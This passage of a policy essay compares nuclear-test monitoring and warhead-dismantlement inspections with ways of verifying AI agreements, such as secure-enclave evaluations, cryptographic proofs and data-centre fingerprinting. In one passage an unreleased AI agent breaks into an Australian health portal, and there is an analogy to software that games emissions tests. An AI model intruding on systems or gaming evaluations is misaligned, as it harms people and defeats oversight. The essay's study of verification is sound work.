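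4. Analysts check the results and publish bulletins giving each event's time, location and magnitude. One version leaves out events that look clearly natural. Every country that has signed the treaty can get the bulletins and the raw data, whether or not it has nuclear weapons.
5. National data centres study the material and advise their governments. They can add evidence of their own, such as satellite images or recordings from other stations.

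In the last step, each country decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The countries that negotiated the treaty wanted to keep that judgement rather than give it to the test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, the IAEA draws its own conclusions. Under the test-ban arrangement, a government does not have to accept a verdict that others may have influenced, but a country without analysts receives the data without a conclusion about whether the event was a test.

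### From magnitude to yield

Analysts estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude. For hard, old rock like that at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, a common formula is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A small revision to an explosion's magnitude changes its estimated yield a great deal. North Korea's explosion of September 2017 had a magnitude of 6.1. Subtracting 4.45 and dividing by 0.75 gives 2.2, and raising 10 to that power gives a yield of about 158 kilotons. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* reports a first magnitude estimate of 5.8, which would have meant about 63 kilotons.

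The choice of formula matters just as much. A formula fitted to Nevada's rock, magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield), would convert the same magnitude of 6.1 to a yield of roughly 490 kilotons. Soviet tests within the 150-kiloton limit could therefore look like violations.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and the system detected every test. The table's magnitudes for the first five tests come from *Monitoring of nuclear tests*, a page from Ukraine's national monitoring centre, and the last comes from the CTBTO. The published yields are from a 2018 study by Yao and others, as listed on *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, a researcher's web page.

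| Test | Magnitude | Yield from the Kazakhstan formula (kilotons) | Published yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| May 2009 | 4.7 | 2 | 7.7 ± 2.0 |
| February 2013 | 5.2 | 10 | 13.5 ± 4.1 |
| January 2016 | 5.2 | 10 | 11.4 ± 4.4 |
| September 2016 | 5.3 | 14 | 18.0 ± 5.9 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 158 | 109.4 ± 48.6 |

The simple formula gives roughly the right size for most of the tests, but its estimate for the 2009 test is far too low. North Korea buried its bombs deep, which weakens the signal for a given yield.

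The first test was the hardest to detect because it was small and the system was only about 60% complete. Even so, 22 seismic stations recorded it, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2017, more than 100 stations contributed to the analysis.

Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. Proof requires radioactive material, usually xenon gas, which can leak from the ground and drift to a monitoring station. A Canadian station detected traces of it after North Korea's 2006 test. None of the system's stations detected any after the 2009 test, and stations in Japan and Russia did not detect xenon from the 2013 test until about eight weeks later.

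### A disputed event and an unfinished treaty

The system is much less reliable for very small explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, which China denied. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two tiny tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. American officials gave a magnitude of 2.75.

The Kazakhstan formula would make that about 5 tonnes of TNT, although analysts never designed it for such small events. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes (Osugi, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). The CTBTO, which can reliably identify explosions only from about 500 tonnes, said it could not determine the cause. Setting off a bomb in a large cavity muffles it, so any explosion could have been much bigger than these estimates. NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, said a muffled blast could have been hundreds of tonnes or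 even a kiloton (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). But he said NORSAR could neither confirm nor deny that a test had taken place.

Norway is an American ally, and the United States had funded NORSAR for decades, but the institute did not endorse the American claim. The German research institute SWP gave the claim more weight. Its paper *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* calls the seismic evidence inconclusive but argues that Germany should seriously consider the possibility that China broke the ban. Governments without nuclear weapons could therefore consult experts outside the United States and China. Few of them could get a comparable second opinion if the United States made an accusation about a Chinese AI model.

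An on-site inspection might settle the Chinese case, but inspections are allowed only once the treaty is in force, and each needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the treaty in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the American and Russian governments both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The monitoring system also has funding problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

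A monitoring system can run for a quarter of a century without a treaty in force and detect violations of the norm against testing, but it cannot hold violators accountable.

### Help for countries with few analysts

Scientists from many countries helped run the third trial's data centre in Virginia, and several of the analysts trained there later worked for the system in Vienna. The United States finished transferring its software to Vienna in 2002. The CTBTO now offers national data centres a free software package and training courses, so a small centre does not have to write its own programs. Norway has paid for NORSAR to train specialists in Central Asia.

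This help probably explains part of the growth from 37 countries in the first trial to 60 in the third. But those figures only measure participation, and a country that hosts a station may still be unable to interpret the data. Ringdal and colleagues warn that developing countries may lack the expertise to judge a suspicious event or argue for an inspection.

The monitoring system's data also help with tsunami warnings and earthquake monitoring. This gives states without nuclear weapons a reason to keep taking part, and gives their seismologists useful work in the years between nuclear tests. When there is no frontier model to test, a small AI institute could similarly justify its staff by having them check the chatbots its government buys.

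### Satellites and open skies

In 1978 France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency, which would have given every country access to the kind of images the superpowers collected for themselves. A UN expert group concluded in 1981 that the agency was feasible. It could have started by analysing other countries' images, then built its own receiving stations and finally launched its own satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the best spy satellites, opposed the plan, and it went no further.

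The test-ban negotiators later considered a satellite system too, but dropped it because of the cost. By then, governments could already buy the kind of images the agency would have offered. France had launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold the images commercially, and governments can now buy far sharper ones. But a country that buys images depends on the seller, who may refuse a sale or sell another buyer exclusive rights.

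The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, allowed its members, eventually 34 of them, to fly unarmed planes with agreed cameras over one another's territory at short notice. Experts from the country being observed flew along. Any member could get copies of the images from any flight by paying for the copying, so a small country without a suitable plane could study the same pictures of a Russian base as the United States did.

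Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty needed the consent of the country below, and the treaty allowed members to leave. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so the remaining members can no longer fly over either country. Seismic monitoring from abroad does not need such consent. If Russia stopped sending data from its own stations, stations in Norway could still record the shaking from an explosion in Russia.

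### What AI development gives away

A developer can train a model without anyone abroad noticing, because training produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. But some parts of AI development are visible from outside.

| Signal | When outsiders can see it | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | After most development is over | What the model can do, if testers draw out its best performance | Models that the company keeps for itself |
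| Incidents | Sometimes before release | What one model did on one occasion | Everything a well-contained model does |
| Data centre construction | Often a year or more before use | Roughly how much computing a site will have | What the computers are doing |
| Chip trade | Months or years before use | Roughly how much computing a country or company could have | Smuggled, resold or domestically made chips |

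Released models, especially open-weight ones, reveal the most. The release of a closed model is also a sign to other governments that an open-weight model with similar hacking skills may follow within months.

Construction gives earlier notice. Satellite images show a data centre's size and cooling equipment, and planning documents may show its power supply. A site that will draw 140 megawatts could hold about 100,000 AI chips if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. This estimate does not show whether the chips will train a new model or answer customers' questions, and no formula converts a number of chips into a capability the way seismic magnitude can be converted into explosive yield. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images and public information as weaker supplements to checks on the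 chips and interviews with staff, and treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate problem.

Some non-frontier states have an advantage like Norway's in the chip trade. Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, South Korea supplies much of their memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need. Their companies' sales records could show a build-up of computing power long before anyone used it. Those records are commercially sensitive, so the governments would need to agree to pool them, perhaps as totals by destination. The totals would become less informative as China made more of its own chips and machines.

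AI incidents are the closest equivalent to seismic waves, because they can cross a border without the developer intending it. An agent that OpenAI had not released broke into the Australian health portal and left traces on a server in Australia, but nobody there noticed them. Even with better detection, a country would see only the models that escaped their developers' control, and might not be able to tell an AI agent from a human hacker.

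National cyber emergency teams could improve their chances of spotting unusual intrusions by adapting the 1978 seismic design. They would routinely exchange a few facts about each suspicious intrusion, such as the time, the methods used and the speed of the commands, and share full logs only when another team asked. A pattern that looked like an ordinary break-in to one country might look different once five countries had reported it in the same week. The teams already have the contacts to start this, and they wouldn't need access to any developer's models.

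## How an outsider can check something it may not see

Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion, but not the dismantling of a warhead. To verify dismantling, inspectors have to go to the warhead, and they are allowed to learn very little about it because its design is a military secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help other countries build nuclear weapons, and forbids its other members to seek that help. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, may therefore need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works.

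Governments that test closed AI models have a similar problem, as would anyone checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement about AI. Scientists have been practising warhead inspections for nearly twenty years, and their exercises give some evidence of what an outsider can confirm under such limits.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Norway and the United Kingdom built one together, and a measurement with it has five steps.

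1. The two sides agree on a property that the object should have. For example, they might agree that it should contain plutonium with a high enough share of plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want.
2. The host places the sealed container in front of a detector, which records the energies of the gamma rays coming out. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at its own energies.
3. An electronic unit works out from these energies whether the object has the agreed property.
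4. The unit shows a green light if it does and a red light if it does not.
5. The unit deletes the measurements.

The host may regard the exact mix of isotopes as secret, so the device shows only whether the mix passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 9 parts plutonium-239 to 1 part plutonium-240. Samples with ratios of 12 to 1 and 15 to 1 would both produce a green light, and the inspector would not learn which one the host used.

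The host must be sure that the inspector learns only the colour of the light, and the inspector must be sure that the device hasn't been rigged and that a green light means the object passed. These demands conflict because the easiest ways to check the device are to look at its raw measurements or take it apart after it has measured a real warhead, and the host can't allow either. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017), reviewing American research with Britain, concluded that the key to effective monitoring was to balance protecting information with providing enough of it.

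The British and Norwegian engineers dealt with the conflict partly by designing the device jointly. They built it in modules from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, then take the original away and examine it. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data. The engineers also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check.

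### Norway and Britain trade places

Britain and Norway began joint research in 2007, which the two governments describe as the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons (Britain) and a state without them (Norway). Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes a mock inspection that was held in Norway in June 2009 and lasted about a week.

To avoid any risk of leaking weapon designs, the countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state with ten bombs left, and Britain played Luvania, whose inspectors had come to watch Torland dismantle one. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, observed the exercise.

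The inspectors first checked the rooms for radioactive material and sealed possible exits. They then monitored every person and container that went in or out, and used the information barrier to check the bomb's container after each stage of dismantlement. They marked each seal with glitter in glue, which sets in a random pattern, and compared photographs to make sure nobody had replaced the seal. Torland's staff took the measurements under the inspectors' supervision. They also supplied the inspectors' pens and numbered notepads, and read the notes before releasing them.

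The barrier gave a green light all four times the inspectors used it. They concluded with high confidence that the object had gone through the declared process, and Torland was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. Torland also had too few escorts, so inspectors could sometimes have taken measurements unsupervised.

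A more serious problem was that nobody could confirm that Torland had put a real weapon into the container at the start. The inspectors could follow the container from room to room, but that didn't prove what was in it, and the barrier could show only that the contents were consistent with a weapon. The two governments call this the "initialization problem". They concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help keep track of a warhead, but that its role in identifying one was unclear.

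In December 2010 Norway played the inspector at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The visit, described in Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), was much less successful than the 2009 inspection. The British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help. They did not provide building plans or discuss how the container was made, and their ambiguous descriptions left the Norwegians unsure what the building was for. The Norwegians could not work out a suitable way to use the radiation detector. The 2010 visit had a narrower purpose, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a host's willingness to explain things matters as much as the equipment.

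In 2012 the team tested the barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then changed it to make the results more accurate. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still described it as a research tool.

They also warned against confusing trust with confidence. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence comes from evidence. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts may think they have established more than they have.

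### Exercises with more countries

Sweden and the United States joined Norway and Britain in 2015 to form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection team succeeded within the simulation and that countries with and without nuclear weapons both contributed.

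In 2024 about 40 people from the four countries took part in an exercise to test continuous monitoring, using a facility no longer in daily use at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Continuous monitoring is meant to show that a site is not secretly producing or maintaining weapons between visits. Earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections, according to Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024).

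A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, began in December 2014 and has 30 member countries plus the European Union. It divides the dismantlement of a warhead into 14 steps and studies how inspectors could monitor each one. Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) says the members have identified a substantial set of tools for this monitoring, but that much technical work remains. Members without nuclear weapons have hosted some of the practical tests. The Belgian Foreign Ministry says Belgium's national nuclear research centre ran a plutonium-measuring exercise for about 30 international experts in 2019.

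The most informative exercise may be NuDiVe, in which the inspectors failed. In April 2022, Germany and France brought experts from 11 countries to a research centre in Jülich, Germany, for the five-day exercise. A radioactive source stood in for about 50 grams of plutonium. Sandia supplied a device that records an object's radiation pattern and can later confirm that it is the same object, without showing anyone the pattern.

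*Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes how the sealing of a container of nuclear material went wrong on the fourth day. The inspectors were supposed to seal the container as soon as the simulated dismantlement ended. The hosts wrongly believed they had to apply the seal in another room, and the inspectors present agreed to the move without asking their team leader. Nobody had checked that room for radioactive material. Only one inspector watched the sealing at first, and one of the room's two cameras stopped working for a few minutes.

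The hosts were confident that nobody had removed anything, but the inspectors said they could not confirm it, so the inspection failed. An evaluation team found that many participants did not know the procedures well enough, partly because the pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a British-American exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process.

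The NuDiVe inspectors refused to certify what they hadn't seen, even after a week of working with friendly colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring. The method inspires less confidence, since a short lapse on one afternoon was enough to spoil it.

Foreign inspectors have not yet verified the dismantling of a real warhead under a treaty. Russia and China do not belong to the 30-country partnership, so its exercises mostly show what governments on fairly good terms can do together.

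### When both sides have a secret

In a warhead inspection, most of the secrets belong to the host. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator may have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

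P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

For example, an evaluator may need to know exactly which version of a model it is testing, while the developer would rather not say. The developer may need to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to find out is to watch the test, but then the developer would see the questions.

Evaluators hide their questions to prevent contamination and, in fields such as biological weapons, to avoid spreading dangerous information. Bucknall and colleagues compare a known test to the published American procedure for measuring car emissions. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the procedure and reduced emissions only during the test.

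After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic pointed out that secret questions make an evaluation harder for outsiders to criticise, and that a developer who knows the method can sometimes help the evaluator get better results. Bucknall and colleagues accept both points but think evaluators can partly address these concerns in other ways, such as a scheme that accredits good evaluators. Their view seems right for the questions themselves, but an institute can still publish its scoring method and the number of questions, as the Canadian institute has recommended.

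### Testing on the developer's premises or by remote query

The simplest way to protect a model is to keep it on the developer's servers and let the evaluator visit or send questions. This is normal practice in 2026 and, apart from travel, adds almost no cost to an ordinary test. It protects the model well but leaves the evaluator's questions exposed, because whoever runs the servers can read them. A developer can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator has no easy way to check. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

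In a remote query system, the evaluator writes a program to examine the model, then sends the program to the developer. If the developer approves it, the program runs on the developer's computers and returns only the agreed results. This could let the evaluator study the model's internal workings without receiving its weights. But the developer sees all of the evaluator's code, including any method the evaluator would prefer to keep secret. The main burden is probably staff time, since somebody has to review every program. Software for this exists, though evaluators do not yet seem to use it routinely for frontier models.

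### Testing inside a protected area of a chip

Some chips can create a secure enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses one to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. The enclave uses a process called attestation to prove what software it is running.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's digital signature.
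2. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The inspectors at Jülich used hashes to check that nobody had changed their photographs.
4. The chip signs the hash. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to use. Most of the software is public, so either side can rebuild it and calculate the expected hash, or ask somebody it trusts to do so.
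5. If everything matches, the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs the test, sends the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down.

Either side may also want to hide parts of its own program. The enclave allows this if the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.

Both sides of this arrangement still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not work together against them. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's lowest-level software. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. They do not count the staff time needed to prepare and approve the software, which could be a bigger burden for a small institute.

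The British institute, Anthropic and the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined ran a first trial in 2024. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on only five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but there were no real secrets to protect.

In a much more serious trial, published in November 2026, Google supplied a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the industry consortium MLCommons supplied private prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark. The research institute AVERI also took part. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Singapore's institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time the technology had protected one organisation's commercial model and another's closed benchmark from each other.

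The Singapore test matters more for a small institute because it kept local questions secret from the developer of a closed model.

Google owned both the model and the cloud used in the trial, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers not to help Google. A cloud company with no stake in the result would have been a better host. The model was also small, and by November 2026 it was well behind the frontier. A frontier model may need many chips working together, which would give both sides more to check.

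Another disadvantage is that evaluators would receive only overall scores, so they could not read the logs to find faults such as cut-off answers and broken tools. The developer and evaluator could agree to release a small sample of answers, or to run an automatic search for such faults inside the enclave.

### Knowing that it is the right model

An enclave's attestation can show that a particular model took the test, but not that customers get the same one. To show that, a developer would also have to serve its customers from attested chips, so that anyone could compare the hashes. This is technically possible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which model, software and standing instructions it has approved, and lets customers check them.

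This kind of check is easier for AI models than for warheads, because two copies of a model have identical hashes and a hash reveals practically nothing about the weights. No two warheads give exactly the same measurements, and a detailed measurement may reveal the design. However, a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need a new test each time, or at least a rule about which changes are large enough to require one.

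Enclaves are probably good enough for a test between a company and a friendly institute. A test between rival governments would be more demanding, and Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate secure device to AI chips, which would guarantee to each side that the other learned only the result. Both governments would also have to trust the device.

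### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model got a particular score on an evaluation without disclosing the model's weights. The evaluator would not have to trust a chip maker, because anyone can check the proof.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the difference matters most for the largest models. The methods that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed in 2025 also let the developer see the whole test, so they protected only the developer. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let a developer prove to an evaluator that it was not recording the test questions. As of 2026, these proofs are still mainly a research subject, and evaluators do not appear to have used one to test a frontier model.

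| Method | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns | Extra cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises or servers | The questions, unless it keeps a promise not to look | The answers | Very little | Normal practice |
| Remote query system | The evaluator's code | The agreed results | Staff time to review each program | Working software, little routine use |
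| Secure enclave | The parts of the evaluator's code that are not hidden | The overall scores and the unhidden parts of the developer's code | Under 5% more computing, plus preparation | Successful trial with a small closed model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The test, in existing methods | Proof that a given model produced the result | A great deal of computing | Research |

For now, it is sensible for most institutes to test on the developer's servers with questions they can risk revealing, and to save their most valuable questions until a developer offers an enclave.

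### Checking what a data centre has done

An agreement between the United States and China might limit how the two countries train models and require them to test the results. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

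Baker and colleagues think that each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, and that using several would make up for the weaknesses of any one. The technical methods still need a lot of research. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, though nobody knows how well these would work in a country that punished people for talking.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to an information barrier for a whole data centre. A device on every connection between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the data going in and out, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors could later pick a hash at random, and the operator would send the original data to a secure facility. The facility would check that the data matched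 the hash and that the declared work produced them. The inspectors would learn the result without seeing the data.

The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. A simple optical part splits the light beam carrying the hashes, so the operator gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive and can confirm that it contains no secrets. This meets the two demands on an information barrier more neatly than swapping modules does, because the operator can watch the output continuously.

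The inspectors would not need to check every record. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding an error. If one in 100 is false, about 320 checks give the same chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many records the data centre produces, so a small team of inspectors could check a very large site.

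Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as hiring a small team of engineers for a few months. A full system would cost much more, since the operator would have to store its data for as long as the agreement required and somebody would have to guard the building. So far it is only a design. It would cover only data centres the inspectors knew about, and it would not settle whether the declared work was allowed.

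### What a neutral country could do

The United States and China could check each other without help. START I, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, relied on the two sides inspecting each other, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that they carried out hundreds of inspections in the treaty's first few years. A neutral country therefore has to offer something the United States and China cannot easily provide for themselves.

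The best contribution a country without frontier AI could make is probably a place to do the checking. Several of the methods above need a secure facility that can re-run part of a country's declared computing, or test its model, without leaking either. China and the United States are unlikely to send model weights to a facility on each other's soil, but both might accept a small data centre in Switzerland or Singapore with guards from both countries. Baker and colleagues list such jointly secured clusters among the things governments still need to build.

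Switzerland has hosted a similar exercise on a small scale. In the Open Nuclear Network's *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, a team simulated an inspection at a former Swiss air defence site to confirm that it held no nuclear weapons. The Swiss, Dutch and Norwegian governments supported the experiment.

Neutral countries could also supply inspectors, who would be most useful when the evidence was ambiguous. If American inspectors had reported the missing camera footage at Jülich and the hosts had been Chinese, many governments would have assumed that each side was defending its own interests. A finding by inspectors from Brazil and Singapore would be easier to believe. These inspectors would need a clear legal right to do their work, or an order like the American one against foreign users in June 2026 could shut them out.

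The third contribution is equipment. Norway helped build an information barrier without knowing how a warhead worked, and the British participants said the Norwegians had challenged some of their long-standing opinions. Engineers from a non-frontier state could build a prototype of Cankaya and colleagues' device, publish it, and invite American and Chinese experts to look for faults. They could start now because the work requires neither a frontier model nor a treaty.

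The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in 2026 for work on how middle powers can make AI safer, and listed evaluation and neutral verification among their possible roles. Governments have moved more slowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no body, including the EU's AI Office, with a named duty to monitor compliance with a ban on some kind of AI. A country that wanted to become a neutral verifier would first have to assign that duty to a specific body.

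### How neutral is a neutral country?

A data centre in Switzerland would be in a neutral location, but its chips would probably come from the United States or China. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and an enclave is only as trustworthy as the company that makes its chip. The Chinese government might reasonably ask whether an American manufacturer would resist pressure from its own government, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. The host could run important checks on both countries' chips and compare the results, though small differences in how the chips do arithmetic would make an exact match difficult. Equipment that does not depend on a trusted processor would be better, if engineers can make it work.

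Neutral inspectors would also depend on other countries' intelligence to find undeclared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. Few non-frontier states have agencies that could find them independently. Like the IAEA, the inspectors would need a way to check the tips they received. Without a right to visit suspected sites, they could only repeat what one side had told them.

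Alliances may be the hardest kind of dependence to remove. Norway, Japan and the Netherlands have much of the necessary skill, but all three are American allies. NORSAR's refusal to endorse the American accusation about a Chinese nuclear test suggests that an ally's scientists can be independent. But relying on that would be risky for China, particularly after the White House persuaded American companies in September 2026 to withhold models from Britain. Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil have better claims to neutrality, though they too buy American chips and cloud services.

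Each of the two frontier states could choose some of the inspectors, and those inspectors could choose a chair from a third group of countries, much as parties to a commercial dispute choose arbitrators. The two states then wouldn't need to agree on a perfectly neutral country. Each would have inspectors it trusted on the team, and neither could control the result.

The need for neutrality also depends on the task. If two governments can check a hash, it hardly matters who runs the computer that produced it. Neutrality matters much more when somebody has to decide whether a broken camera is an accident or a reason to reject the inspection. Good equipment and clear procedures would reduce the number of these decisions, but the warhead exercises suggest some would always remain.

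Even perfect verification would show only whether the parties had kept to the terms of the agreement. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below a computing limit, or that a model scored below a threshold on a test of hacking skill. Baker and colleagues point out that whether such limits keep people safe is a separate question. A weak test would give misleading results even if both sides could prove that nobody had tampered with it.

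Governments could practise inspections before anyone negotiates an agreement. An AI version of the Norwegian exercise could take place within months. Singapore could host it and play a frontier state with a secret model. An ordinary open-weight model could stand in for the secret one if everyone agreed not to look up its weights. Engineers from an American and a Chinese company could play the inspectors, and would see firsthand how little an evaluator can learn from a closed model.

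## Does taking part require building frontier models?

A neutral country can help verify an AI agreement only if the United States and China reach one and accept its help. Some people doubt that they would. They think a government whose companies don't build frontier models will always need someone else's permission to take part, and that building such models is the only reliable way to have a say.

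### The case for building

The first argument that taking part requires building frontier models is that a serious safety agreement would make developers test more, slow down or leave some models untrained, and only a country with such developers can promise that. If Tanzania renounced superintelligence, for example, no American company would change its plans.

Supporters of building frontier models also doubt that outsiders can test them well. Engineers who have trained large models know how these models tend to fail and how much extra training it might take to bring out a hidden skill. A government without such engineers has to learn this second-hand.

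Another worry is dependence on the states that produce frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to these models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users.

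Finally, supporters of building frontier models argue that larger powers consult a country with nothing to trade and then ignore it. African governments have some reason to agree. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, and none was African. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. But five of the eleven were Latin American states with no frontier developer, so not having one cannot explain why African states were left out.

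### An agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, shows what an agreement might look like if it started with the countries that build frontier models. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

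An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both would have to agree to every council decision, and either could veto a decision of the technical body that runs the inspections. The council would also appoint that body's head, adopt its budget and fund it. It could invite selected countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

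Other countries would still have extensive duties. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model in the middle range, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing at the site. Brazil would have no such right over training in the United States. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions.

The draft's commentary compares the council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections. The comparison is weak, since that board has 35 members and none has a veto. The better argument for a small council is that two governments can change a technical limit faster than 35 can.

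However, the draft does not show that only countries building frontier models matter. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a joint American and Chinese pause. The two governments would therefore need other countries to hold back as well. The draft also says the council might grow to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", which could mean a country that makes chip equipment but has no frontier model.

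Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a broader starting group of China and all the NATO states, most of which have no frontier developer. In Finke's scenario, the great powers comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations. That damage would harm them more if they still gained from trade with countries that lack advanced AI, so those countries' opinions would matter.

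Both proposals are researchers' ideas, and neither is close to adoption. According to the November 2025 draft, the political will for it does not exist. Even if a country built a frontier model to win a seat on the council, the agreement could forbid it to train the next one.

### The case against building

Opponents reply that a government can hire testers and share their work. Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Other national institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, so the United States now relies partly on tools from a country without a domestically owned frontier developer.

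Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue that the British institute can act as an honest broker because it is not a product of either AI superpower. A country would find this role harder if one of its own companies competed with OpenAI and DeepSeek. For example, a Swiss finding about a Chinese model would be less convincing if a Swiss company sold a competing model.

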